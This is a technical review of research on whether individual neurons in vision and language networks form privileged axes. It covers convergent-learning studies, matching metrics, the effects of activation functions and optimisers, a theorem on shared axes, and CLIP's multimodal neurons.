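Researchers can also test the neuron basis without naming any concepts, by training two networks separately and checking whether their units match. If a layer's axes were arbitrary, two networks could arrange images in the same way and still have quite different units. Suppose one network has the units A and B from the two-unit example at the start, and another has U and V. The distances between the dog, car and grass patches are the same in both networks, but the best pairing of units, A with U and B with V, gives correlations of −0.40 and 0.97, which average 0.29. If training reliably produced A and B, the second network would have them too, and the average would be 1.

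### Four copies of AlexNet

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four slightly modified AlexNets on ImageNet, varying only the random starting weights. The four were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. The researchers correlated each unit in one network with each unit in the same layer of another, over all the validation images and positions.

Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. A *semi-matching* gives each unit in the first network its most similar partner in the second, even if several units share that partner. A *matching* does not let units share a partner. For most of the units with a close partner, both methods chose the same pair. Where the methods differed, the matching often chose a much less similar partner. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters for faces and the other five, so a matching would have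 to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units whose best partner correlates at 0.5 or less | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |
| Lowest error when predicting one network from the other | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The second row comes from a follow-up experiment that tested whether a unit without a partner corresponds to a combination of units in the other network. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear map to predict one network's units from the other's, with a penalty that pushed weights towards zero. A map that predicts nothing would probably have an error of about 0.5, since the heaviest penalty gave roughly that error in every layer.

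In the first two layers, a unit in one network could be predicted fairly well from a few units in the other, on average 4.7 in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. If the two networks had differed by an arbitrary rotation, each prediction would have needed nearly all the units. Li and colleagues conclude that these layers mix a single-unit code with a "slightly distributed" one.

The results for the later layers, where one would look for concepts such as dogs and wheels, are harder to interpret. Predictions were poor in these layers even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't explain why. At conv5, the error was lower with a moderate penalty (0.436) than with none (0.484), even though the map without a penalty could have used the same weights. This suggests a problem with fitting the maps, so the high errors are weak evidence that the networks had learned different things.

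The study also has no rotated networks for comparison. It can't show whether a correlation of 0.5 is more than arbitrary axes would achieve.

### Matching layers of different sizes

A strict one-to-one matching requires two layers with the same number of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by letting a unit divide itself among several partners:

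1. Show both networks the same images and list each unit's activation for every image.
2. Subtract each unit's average and rescale its list to length 1, so that the product of two lists, added up over the images, is their correlation.
3. Give each network a total weight of 1, divided equally among its units. In layers of three and six units, each unit has a weight of 1/3 or 1/6.
4. Distribute the first network's weight over the second network's units so that every unit receives exactly its own weight and similar units are paired as far as possible.

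The resulting score is

s = max Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* in one network and unit *j* in the other, and Pᵢⱼ is the weight that passes between them. Khosla and Williams compare the problem to shipping goods between two sets of warehouses as cheaply as possible. When the layers are the same size, splitting a unit brings no benefit, and the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. The *soft matching distance* uses the same plan but adds up squared distances between the units' lists instead of correlations, then takes the square root.

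An example with three networks shows why semi-matching can mislead. Networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while network Z has six units, a copy of every unit in X and Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect score from X to Z and from Y to Z, as if X and Y were both the same as Z, although they score 0 with each other. Soft matching can assign only half of each X unit's weight to its copy in Z and must assign the rest to an unrelated unit, so X and Z score 0.5, as do Y and Z.

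Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one network's axes, as Bau and colleagues had done with AlexNet, but measured how well the axes matched another network instead of a list of concepts. The match got worse as the rotation increased. This happened with two ResNet20s that had different starting weights, with a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last comparison is the least demanding, because both datasets consist of small photographs of everyday subjects.

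### The 2025 audit

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) extended the comparison to dozens of vision models and scored each pair of layers in three ways. The *linear* score allows any weighted combination of one network's units to predict a unit in the other. The *Procrustes* score allows only rotations and reflections, so it measures whether the two layers have the same geometry. The *permutation* score allows only a reordering of the units.

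The linear score was always the highest, but the Procrustes score came close to it. Most of the difference between two trained networks is therefore a rotation, with little stretching. Permutation scores were lower. All three scores fell with depth.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the units' axes mattered by rotating one of two networks that differed only in their random seed. The table gives the lowest and highest permutation scores across the convolutional layers of networks trained on ImageNet.

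| Network | Original units | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 |

The reported drop in matching score after rotation ranges from 10% to 202% across the layers of ResNet18. A positive score can't drop by more than 100% without becoming negative, so these percentages must be relative to the rotated score. In the most affected layer, the original units matched about three times as well as the rotated axes. The smallest difference in ResNet50 was 2.6%, and when ResNet50 was trained on CIFAR-100, at least one layer matched slightly better after rotation.

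The right-hand column also shows that a matching score means little by itself. Randomly rotated axes averaged as much as 0.74 in one layer, which can happen if a few strong patterns, such as overall brightness, affect nearly every axis. A correlation above 0.5, the standard in Li and colleagues' figures, therefore doesn't prove that two networks have learned the same unit.

The axes also recurred in networks trained without labels. Rotation reduced the average permutation score by 15% in a pair of self-supervised ResNet50s. It made no detectable difference in vision transformers, but Kapoor and colleagues examined only the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the image patches. They didn't test the hidden units inside the MLP blocks, where rotation would probably matter more.

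They also tracked agreement during training and found that nearly all of it formed in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), well before accuracy levelled off. They infer that the images and the architecture drive agreement more than the final solution to the task does. One epoch of ImageNet is over a million labelled photographs, so the timing alone doesn't separate the effect of the images from that of the labels. The self-supervised networks followed the same course, which is better evidence that labels aren't necessary.

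However, Kapoor and colleagues used the Procrustes score for this part of the study. This score shows when two networks develop the same geometry, but their units could come to match earlier or later.

### Axes shared with the visual cortex

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Khosla and colleagues found axes that were consistent between people, and between sensory cortex and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that these axes have practical advantages over others, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. If that is right, researchers have a reason to study the axes even where they can't name what a unit responds to.

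Comparing models unit by unit can also reveal differences that looser comparisons miss. Khosla and Williams compared four networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. A linear map from each network predicted the brain responses about equally well, whether the network was convolutional or a transformer. Under soft matching, which compares individual units, the convolutional networks scored higher as models of the ventral stream, the brain pathway associated with recognising objects.

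Kapoor and colleagues made a similar comparison of four people's visual cortices and found soft-matching scores close to the Procrustes scores, so rotating one person's axes would hardly improve the match with another's. This is evidence about *voxels*, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons and whose activity a scanner records as one number. Two people could have similar voxels because their brains have a similar layout, even if no neuron in one had a counterpart in the other.

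### Weaker agreement in language models

De Varda and colleagues applied a similar test to 12 language models, using 627 sentences in place of photographs. They paired each unit in one model with its most strongly correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on sentences they had not used for the pairing. When one model in each pair was Pythia-160M, a small research model, the correlation averaged 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small, but the original units did better in all 12 pairs. Pairing Pythia-160M with a second version trained from a different random seed gave a correlation of only 0.30.

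The researchers also searched for the rotation that would produce the best match and tested it on new sentences. It matched far better than the original units in every model. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available. They report that in Khosla and colleagues' 2026 paper, the units of convolutional networks and the axes of human sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation.

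De Varda and colleagues suggest that language models may need to reuse units more, because each unit must help with grammar, meaning and reasoning. But they measured the residual stream, where individual axes are less likely to be special, so the contrast may be partly due to that choice. A fairer comparison would use the hidden units of the language models' MLP blocks.

The gap may not be small everywhere in vision networks, either. The lowest permutation score in each of the four audited networks was below 0.3, but Kapoor and colleagues describe agreement in the deeper layers as above 0.5. That description can only refer to the looser scores.

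In Pythia models, Kapoor and colleagues found that geometric agreement peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text. De Varda and colleagues found that unit-level agreement in these models, measured by the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones, grew most after about 60 billion. At least in Pythia, the axes continue to become more alike after geometric agreement has peaked.

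### Agreement that mixed units hide

Two networks could also learn the same features but have poorly matched units because they combine those features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much this lowers the correlation between units. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its partner responds equally to *n* independent features, including that one, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

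The score falls further if both networks mix features. Suppose one network has units for features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other has units for 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each unit then shares one of its two features with its closest match in the other network, and their correlation is 0.5. With three features per unit and one shared, it is 0.33. Two networks with identical features could therefore look as different as Li and colleagues' networks did at conv4.

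Longon and colleagues checked that this happens in small trained networks. They gave pairs of networks 64 features and only 8, 16 or 32 units, and found that networks with different starting weights mixed the same features differently. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the latents instead of the units. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because those networks had kept fewer features in common. They also tested untrained autoencoders to check that the improvement didn't come simply from having more numbers, most of them zero.

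In pairs of image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, matching the latents also raised the scores in deep layers. Linear prediction of one network from another improved only when it used the first network's latents to predict the second's original units. Predictions of human brain responses improved in the same way.

These results weaken any argument that networks learned different features because their unit-by-unit scores are low. They are less decisive about superposition in real networks, because better matches between latents are evidence that units are mixtures, but not that features outnumber units. The same is true of the split units in *PURE*. Latents from separate networks may also match less well than the underlying features do, because autoencoders add variation of their own. Fel and colleagues found that two standard dictionaries for the same network agreed only moderately.

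### What a shared axis leaves open

A unit that recurs across networks doesn't have to correspond to a human concept. Khosla and Williams, whose results support shared axes, think most hidden units have no meaning people can recognise. Any pressure that acts on all networks alike can produce the same axis in each. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), for example, attributes shared axes to the constraints of hard tasks, and those constraints could favour a useful pattern even if people have no name for it.

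Separately trained networks can also share dimensions of representation, which need not line up with a single unit in any of the networks. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (2025) compared more than 200,000 dimensions from varied vision networks and found some that recur across architectures and training tasks. These include dimensions that track scene content as well as simple image statistics.

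Separately trained networks might also learn the same units that mix unrelated things. Li and colleagues asked whether networks consistently learn units that respond to both faces and wheels because such units are useful, or whether these units are accidents of a particular training run. One test would be to retrain InceptionV1 from several starting points and look for counterparts of its unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts. If every network had a unit with this combination, the mixture would be a regular product of training. The combination would be an accident if cat faces and car fronts were mixed with different features each time, even though the networks might learn the same individual features in every run.

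## What in architecture and training makes neuron axes special

If the axes of separately trained networks match more closely than expected by chance, something the networks share must set those axes apart from other directions. The leading candidate is the activation function, because most networks apply it to each unit separately. The optimiser, the training task and steps such as normalisation could also contribute.

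### How ReLU breaks the symmetry

Brown and colleagues start with a two-layer network with no activation function. It computes W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weights. If a rotation O changes the first layer's output to OW₁x, replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ cancels the rotation and leaves the network's output the same for every input. The task therefore doesn't favour one set of axes for the middle layer over another.

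Applying ReLU after the rotation prevents this. Suppose unit A computes a positive total for patches with fur and a negative one otherwise, and unit B does the same for wheels. A 45-degree rotation replaces them with P = (A + B)/√2 and Q = (B − A)/√2.

| Patch | A, B before ReLU | A, B after ReLU | P, Q before ReLU | P, Q after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2, −2 | 2, 0 | 0, −2.8 | 0, 0 |
| Car | −2, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2.8 | 0, 2.8 |
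| Dog beside a car | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.8, 0 | 2.8, 0 |
| Empty road | −2, −2 | 0, 0 | −2.8, 0 | 0, 0 |

The original units give a different output for each patch, but the rotated units give the same output for the dog and the empty road, so the two can't be separated in any later layer. Adding 3 to P and Q before the ReLU would keep the dog's output different from the empty road's, but every total would then be positive, so ReLU would change nothing and the layer would be linear.

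A rotation after ReLU, like the one in the AlexNet test, loses no information because the next weights can reverse it. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this to machine precision in a small network with 16 hidden units.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes can pass through an activation function. They looked for matrices M for which some other matrix N satisfies

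ReLU(Mz) = N ReLU(z)

for every list of totals z. With no activation function, any invertible M works. With ReLU, M can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. With a sigmoid, it can only reorder them. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, the permitted changes are also limited to reordering and rescaling.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a five-layer convolutional network that was about 87% accurate on CIFAR-10. They changed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling of the units. This usefully adds to the similar experiment by Brown and colleagues because both changes disrupt the later layers, but those layers can exactly undo only the reordering and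 rescaling.

### Where in a network the argument applies

| Place | What acts on each unit separately | Special axes, by this argument? |
|---|---|---|
| After a ReLU in a convolutional network | ReLU | yes |
| Hidden units of a transformer's MLP block | GELU or a similar function | yes |
| Queries and keys in a transformer's attention | nothing | no |
| A transformer's residual stream | at most a scaling factor per axis | mostly not |

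Attention compares image patches by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. If an invertible matrix transforms all the queries, a matching transformation of the keys leaves every dot product unchanged, so this comparison gives the individual coordinates of a query no special role.

Every block in a transformer reads the residual stream through one set of weights and adds its result back through another. Rotating the stream and all these weights together therefore leaves the computation unchanged except for normalisation, which usually multiplies each axis by its own learned factor. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* treats this factor as the only source of approximation in its account of transformers.

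Elhage and colleagues point out that their basic model of superposition has no special axes because its hidden units have no activation function. Its five features form a pentagon, which can be at any angle to the axes of the two hidden units. To study how features line up with units, they had to add a ReLU to the hidden layer.

### Removing the activation function

Some residual networks apply an activation function to the residual stream, and others don't. ResNet-50 applies a ReLU each time a block adds its result to the stream, while ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers, does not. To study the effect of this difference, Godfrey and colleagues repeated Network Dissection's rotation test on both networks. In the original test, rotating AlexNet's axes had removed 80% of the concepts that matched individual units.

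Researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt, and a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU after each residual addition. All three were trained to classify ImageNet, and the modified ResNet reached 76.1% accuracy. Rotating the neuron axes lowered the share of axes that matched a concept in the ordinary ResNet, made no difference in the modified one, and raised the share in ConvNeXt.

This is the most direct evidence that the activation function gives units their advantage in matching concepts, but it has two weaknesses. First, the networks without the ReLU matched far fewer concepts to begin with, so rotation had fewer matches to remove. Second, when Godfrey and colleagues tested layers inside the residual blocks, the share of matching axes tended to rise with rotation even in the ordinary ResNet. They call this result surprising and don't explain it. Their theory covers the ends of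 residual blocks better than the insides, because the skip connection carries the block's input past the change of axes.

### Moving the special axes

If the activation function makes the units' axes special, a function that acts along other directions should make those directions special instead. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* tests this on small autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. One had 24 units in its middle layer, and its activation function applied tanh, an S-shaped curve, along 48 directions other than the units' axes.

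The method sweeps a cone through the plane containing each pair of these directions and records the share of images whose activations fall inside it. The cone reaches about 26 degrees to each side of its centre. After training, the share peaked as the cone passed over the chosen directions, in some planes at around 90% of the images. An untrained network had no such peaks, and no clusters formed along the units' own axes. The layer before the measurement had no activation function, so the clusters came from training moving the weights, not simply from tanh squashing the values.

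That experiment didn't include an activation function that treats all directions alike. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compares such a function with ordinary tanh. Ordinary tanh acts on each unit separately, so it turns the activations (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76). Bird's alternative applies tanh to the length of the whole activation vector and keeps its direction, which gives (0.63, 0.63). The two functions give the same output only when the vector lies along a unit's axis.

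The autoencoders' activations tended to gather into narrow clusters arranged around the axes with ordinary tanh, but to stay spread out with the alternative. The same difference appeared between versions of leaky ReLU. Bird also found preliminary signs that clustering was associated with larger reconstruction errors, so special axes may make reconstruction less accurate.

Bird used autoencoders partly because classifiers have another source of special axes. A classifier has one output unit per category, so its last layer distinguishes those axes whatever the activation function. Autoencoders avoid this confound, but experiments on them leave open how much the activation function matters in a large image classifier, where both influences are present.

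### From special axes to meaningful ones

Breaking the symmetry explains why training might favor some axes, but not why those axes should match concepts such as dogs or wheels. One possible link is the energy that neural activity uses. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes two neurons that encode two independent quantities. Because firing rates can't be negative, the arrangement that uses the least energy has each neuron encode one quantity.

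Suppose two quantities are each equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries one of them must add 1 to stay at or above zero. A neuron that carries a 45-degree mixture must add √2, because the mixture can fall to −√2. The two neurons' total average squared activity is 2.67 when each carries one quantity and 4.67 when each carries a mixture, which is 75% more for the same information.

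ReLU also keeps activations from going negative, so image networks could similarly favour a separate unit for each quantity. But whether separate units reduce total activity depends on the quantities being independent. Cars and roads often appear together, so one unit for both might need less activity than a unit for each. Most image networks are also trained without an explicit penalty on activity. Training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation doesn't change.

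### Batch normalisation, dropout and width

Zhou and colleagues varied one training choice at a time in an AlexNet trained on Places to see how each affected concept matching. Three networks trained from different starting weights matched similar numbers of concepts.

| Version | Accuracy | Effect on conv5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.0% | – |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | far fewer matching concepts |
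| Dropout removed | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's totals to a standard average and spread. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that it "whitens" the activations, giving them the same spread in every direction, and so lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. The result would resemble their random rotations, which make concept matches disappear without reducing accuracy.

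This explanation is doubtful. Batch normalisation treats each unit separately and, unlike full whitening, does not remove the correlations between units. Godfrey and colleagues analyse its symmetries and find that it adds freedom to rescale units, but not to rotate them. The ReLU that follows also acts on each unit separately.

Batch normalisation doesn't prevent concept detectors from forming in other networks. ResNet and DenseNet, which both use it throughout, matched the most concepts in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of architectures. Part of their lead comes from having more units, since VGG matched the most concepts per unit. Godfrey and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, and its units still matched concepts better than rotated axes did. The drop in AlexNet may therefore depend on something particular to that network.

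Whitening can help align axes with concepts. Once the activations have the same spread in every direction, any rotation leaves them whitened. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, replaces a batch normalisation layer with a whitening step and a learned rotation that turns chosen axes towards labelled examples of chosen concepts. They report no loss of accuracy. In the interpretable CNNs of Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), an extra loss term rewards each filter for responding to a single part of a single kind of object, without using concept labels. The effect on accuracy varied between tasks. Meaningful axes therefore need not reduce accuracy much, but these results don't establish how far ordinary training goes towards producing them.

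Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Because it acts on units rather than arbitrary directions, it could also help make their axes special. Zhou and colleagues removed dropout from AlexNet's fully connected layers but measured the effect at conv5, so their result is weak evidence for this. Accuracy also fell slightly, so the change could come from poorer training in general.

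Experiments on layer width bear on the idea that units respond to mixtures of concepts because a layer has too few units. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 units to 768, and fed each unit's average activation directly to the classifier. Units in the wider layer matched many more concepts, and accuracy was about half a point lower. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, added few more concepts.

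The first result could come from the added width or from the new classifier, which connects each unit's average directly to the scene categories and might by itself favour units with a clear meaning. The levelling off is easier to interpret because only the width changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts wouldn't help it classify scenes. Broden may also lack names for what the extra units detect. On the mixture view, widening should help only until each useful feature has its own unit. The levelling off is consistent with this view but doesn't prove it.

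### What the training task contributes

Training also affects which concepts the axes match. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 self-supervised networks, including one trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A ResNet-18 trained to write captions had many object detectors, so training can produce them without category labels.

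Object and part detectors began to appear in the Places AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. That is just over one pass through its 2.4 million photographs, and a thirtieth of the way through training. Some units later changed what they detected, including one that switched from roads to cars.

A unit can also keep its concept when the network is retrained on a new task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on Places, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture. What a unit detects after retraining therefore depends partly on what it detected before, not only on which axes best suit the new task.

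The finding that self-supervised networks have weaker object detectors may apply only to the methods of that period. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) compared vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. They used each network's units to predict one person's brain responses to photographs, kept the units with the largest weights, and refitted the prediction with only those. If a small share of units predicts the responses better than the same share of randomly rotated axes, the useful information is concentrated in individual units.

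It was more concentrated after self-supervised training, and after CLIP's training on images with captions, than after ordinary training on ImageNet labels. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because brain responses aren't object labels. But together they make it hard to claim that units get their special status from human labels.

### Special axes where the theory predicts none

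Robinson and Bonner's results also challenge the explanation based on activation functions. They measured activity at the outputs of layers with no activation function, where the units should do no better than rotated axes if that explanation were right. In several transformers the units did clearly better, and in some they did as well as principal components, the axes of greatest variation.

One explanation is that a few axes in these networks have unusually large activations, as other researchers have found in transformers. Such axes would resemble principal components and could dominate the prediction without matching any concept. This would still leave open what made those axes stand out.

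Robinson and Bonner report that the leading explanation for why neuron axes are special is the optimiser. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, and this direction is the same whichever axes describe it. Adam, the optimiser used to train most transformers, instead scales each weight's step separately, dividing it by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

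Adam trains a network differently depending on the axes used to describe its weights, even when the architecture treats all axes alike. Suppose the gradients for two weights are 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, while Adam changes both equally. If the same weights are described along axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradients become 2.8 and −1.4, and Adam again takes steps of equal size, 1 and −1. In the original coordinates, these steps move the first weight by 1.4 and leave the second unchanged.

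This shows only that Adam could favour the units' axes. De Varda and colleagues also suggest that Adam and operations that act on each axis separately may be reasons why language models' axes beat random rotations, but like Robinson and Bonner, they don't test Adam's role. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which transformers learned to work with a rotated residual stream, so the architecture doesn't seem to need particular axes there.

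The Adam explanation doesn't easily account for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt is normally trained with a version of Adam, yet Godfrey and colleagues found that its units matched concepts less often than rotated axes did. Perhaps Adam gives some axes large activations without making them match concepts. Adam also isn't necessary for special axes, since *The Spotlight Resonance Method* found them in networks trained by gradient descent with momentum, which doesn't scale the updates to each weight separately.

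The early layers may also influence which axes later layers use. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first few layers into a second, froze them, and trained the second network's other layers from scratch. Freezing only two blocks made the later units of the two networks match much better, both in ConvNeXts trained on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers trained on ImageNet. A residual stream carries early activations forward largely unchanged, which favors keeping the same axes in the later layers that add to it.

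### Training networks towards and away from particular axes

If some axes suit a network better, forcing it to use others should lower its accuracy. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* by training 180 networks on CIFAR-10. They added a loss term that rewarded either a high or a low score on Khosla and Williams's soft matching between one layer and the same layer of a reference network.

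Srivastava and colleagues trained 100 AlexNets and 80 smaller convolutional networks for 20 epochs each. For every layer tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away from it, and the difference grew with depth. They conclude that privileged axes help performance when a network has constraints such as ReLU.

However, the soft-matching score depends on what a layer encodes as well as on its axes. Pushing a network towards a trained reference also gives it information about what the reference has learned, which alone could raise its accuracy. Pushing a network away may force it to discard useful features. A fairer test would push a third group towards a rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information along different axes. If these networks did worse than those pushed towards the original, the axes would be the likely reason.

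### A theorem about hard tasks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi try to prove that demanding tasks force networks to share axes. They reason that a hard task has fewer good solutions than an easy one, so any two of its solutions should be more alike.

One way to compare two networks, A and B, is by each unit's total just before the activation function. The networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map that loses no information, plus a constant for each unit, turns A's totals into B's for every input. They are *strongly aligned* if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B with the same totals, up to a scaling factor. Two layers that differ by a rotation are weakly but not strongly aligned.

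With ReLU, a unit's axis is *used* if the unit's pre-activation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, the next layer gives the unit nonzero weight, and no other unit has the same zero boundary. A unit whose pre-activation is always positive acts like a linear unit, and one whose pre-activation is always negative contributes nothing.

Let *m* be the smallest number of used axes with which any network of the given design can solve the task to a chosen standard, and let *d* be the number of units in A's layer. If A meets that standard and the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer and the next, then

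share of A's axes with a counterpart in B ≥ *m* / *d*

For example, if a task forces a 256-unit layer to use at least 192 axes, at least 75% of its axes must have a counterpart.

The proof depends on the bend in ReLU's graph, which units A and B from the fur-and-wheels example illustrate. If the wheels total stays at 1 while the fur total rises steadily from −2 to 2, unit A's output after ReLU stays at zero until the fur total reaches 0, then rises. Any total in the next layer that gives unit A nonzero weight therefore changes slope where the fur total is 0.

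In a network with the rotated units P and Q, the bends occur at different inputs. P becomes positive when the fur total passes −1, and Q falls to zero when the fur total reaches 1. Weak alignment at the next layer would require a linear map from one network's totals to the other's. A linear map can stretch or combine changes of slope, but it can't move them to different inputs, and a map that loses no information can't erase them. The two networks therefore can't be weakly aligned there. Alignment would require the second network to have a unit whose total is zero on exactly the same inputs as unit A's, which would make it a scaled copy of unit A.

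Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, under further conditions, agreement between networks at their final layer spreads back through the earlier layers. They call this *zippering*, after a pattern in AlexNet-like networks trained from different starting weights. A linear map from one network to another predicts unit values well just before each activation function, but less well just after it. On their account, each activation function makes the networks less alike, and the next set of weights makes them more alike again by discarding what the task doesn't need.

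### How far real networks meet its conditions

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned, so Yamins and Nayebi give a second version of the bound, which subtracts a penalty for the mismatch at the two layers. The penalty includes a constant they haven't calculated, which means the bound doesn't yet give a figure for any real network.

Nobody knows *m* for a task such as ImageNet either. Yamins and Nayebi argue that it is probably a moderate or large part of a layer's width, because networks usually improve when made larger. But this improvement shows only that the extra units are useful, and the task may not require them. The bound also weakens as layers widen. If scene classification required 200 axes in conv5, the guaranteed share would be 78% with 256 units but only 10% with 2,048.

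Godfrey and colleagues came close to testing how much strong alignment accompanies weak alignment. They joined the early layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between. When this layer could apply any linear map, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell noticeably, though by less than 10 points at all but one layer. Units in separate networks therefore correspond to a large extent, but a linear map captures some structure that pairing units misses. This is consistent with the theorem, since good accuracy doesn't require exact weak alignment, and some units may not be used.

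Brown and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this account. They widened a ResNet20 by up to 32 times and found that the match between the units of two trained networks hardly changed. At all but the smallest widths, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. CIFAR-10 may be too easy to force a wide network to use most of its axes, in which case the theorem guarantees little. Yamins and Nayebi also suggest that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but a very wide network trained on small photographs is far from minimal.

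In transformers, the theorem covers the hidden units of MLP blocks and, under extra conditions, whole attention heads, but not the individual numbers in their queries and keys. It doesn't cover the axes of the residual stream, which could explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no advantage for the original axes in the class token of vision transformers. Layer normalisation causes a further problem for zippering because it removes any amount added equally to every axis. Yamins and Nayebi use this freedom to construct two networks that produce identical outputs from inputs that no linear map can relate.

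The theorem also gives no reason to expect units with a single meaning. If a task needed a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a weakly aligned network would need one too.

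## CLIP's multimodal and person neurons

CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, has units called multimodal neurons that respond to the same person or theme in photographs, drawings and written words. A photograph of a man looks nothing like the letters of his name, so these units are among the best evidence that a single unit can encode a concept rather than an appearance.

### Learning from captions

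CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn together from 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding. For an image embedding v and a text embedding u, the cosine similarity is

sim = (v · u) / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

Training raises this similarity for images paired with their own captions and lowers it for mismatched pairs. To classify a new image, a user writes candidate labels such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP selects the one most similar to the image.

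Suppose the training images include a photo of Barack Obama and a photo of Donald Trump, each in a dark suit at a microphone. A classifier trained on ImageNet could label both photos "suit" or "microphone", but CLIP has to match each photo to its own caption, which probably names the speaker.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that this is why CLIP has units for public figures. They point out that language models tend to learn abstract topics, so to align images with text, either the text encoder must lose those topics or the image encoder must develop counterparts. They found similar units in an earlier version of the model that was trained to predict text rather than to match images with text, so the matching task doesn't seem to be necessary. They didn't train the same image encoder without text, which would have tested the explanation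 more directly.

### Examining the last convolutional layer

Goh and colleagues mainly studied RN50x4, a version of CLIP whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They looked at the encoder's last convolutional layer. *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis that later retested ten of the layer's units, reports that the layer has 2,560 units, each with a 9 by 9 activation map. An attention step then pools the maps into an embedding of 640 numbers.

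For each unit, Goh and colleagues looked at the images and the English words, printed as pictures, that activated it most. They also generated images to activate it. For units that respond to both faces and text, they avoided a jumbled picture by steering each generated image towards one theme, using a linear probe trained to recognise that theme in an earlier layer. Steering towards the face theme pushes the image towards a face for any unit, so only the face's identity or expression is informative.

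Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 units interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, and 6% had no clear meaning. If the sample is representative, about 460 of the 2,560 units are polysemantic. These units often respond to things that are superficially linked. One, for example, responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suggest that these mixtures may be left over from early training, when the network couldn't yet distinguish similar words, or may help it represent more concepts.

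In their experience, units were also easier to interpret than random directions, but they report no rotation test like the one on AlexNet.

### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

Unit 244 in RN50x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people in photographs but doesn't respond significantly to drawn faces or text.

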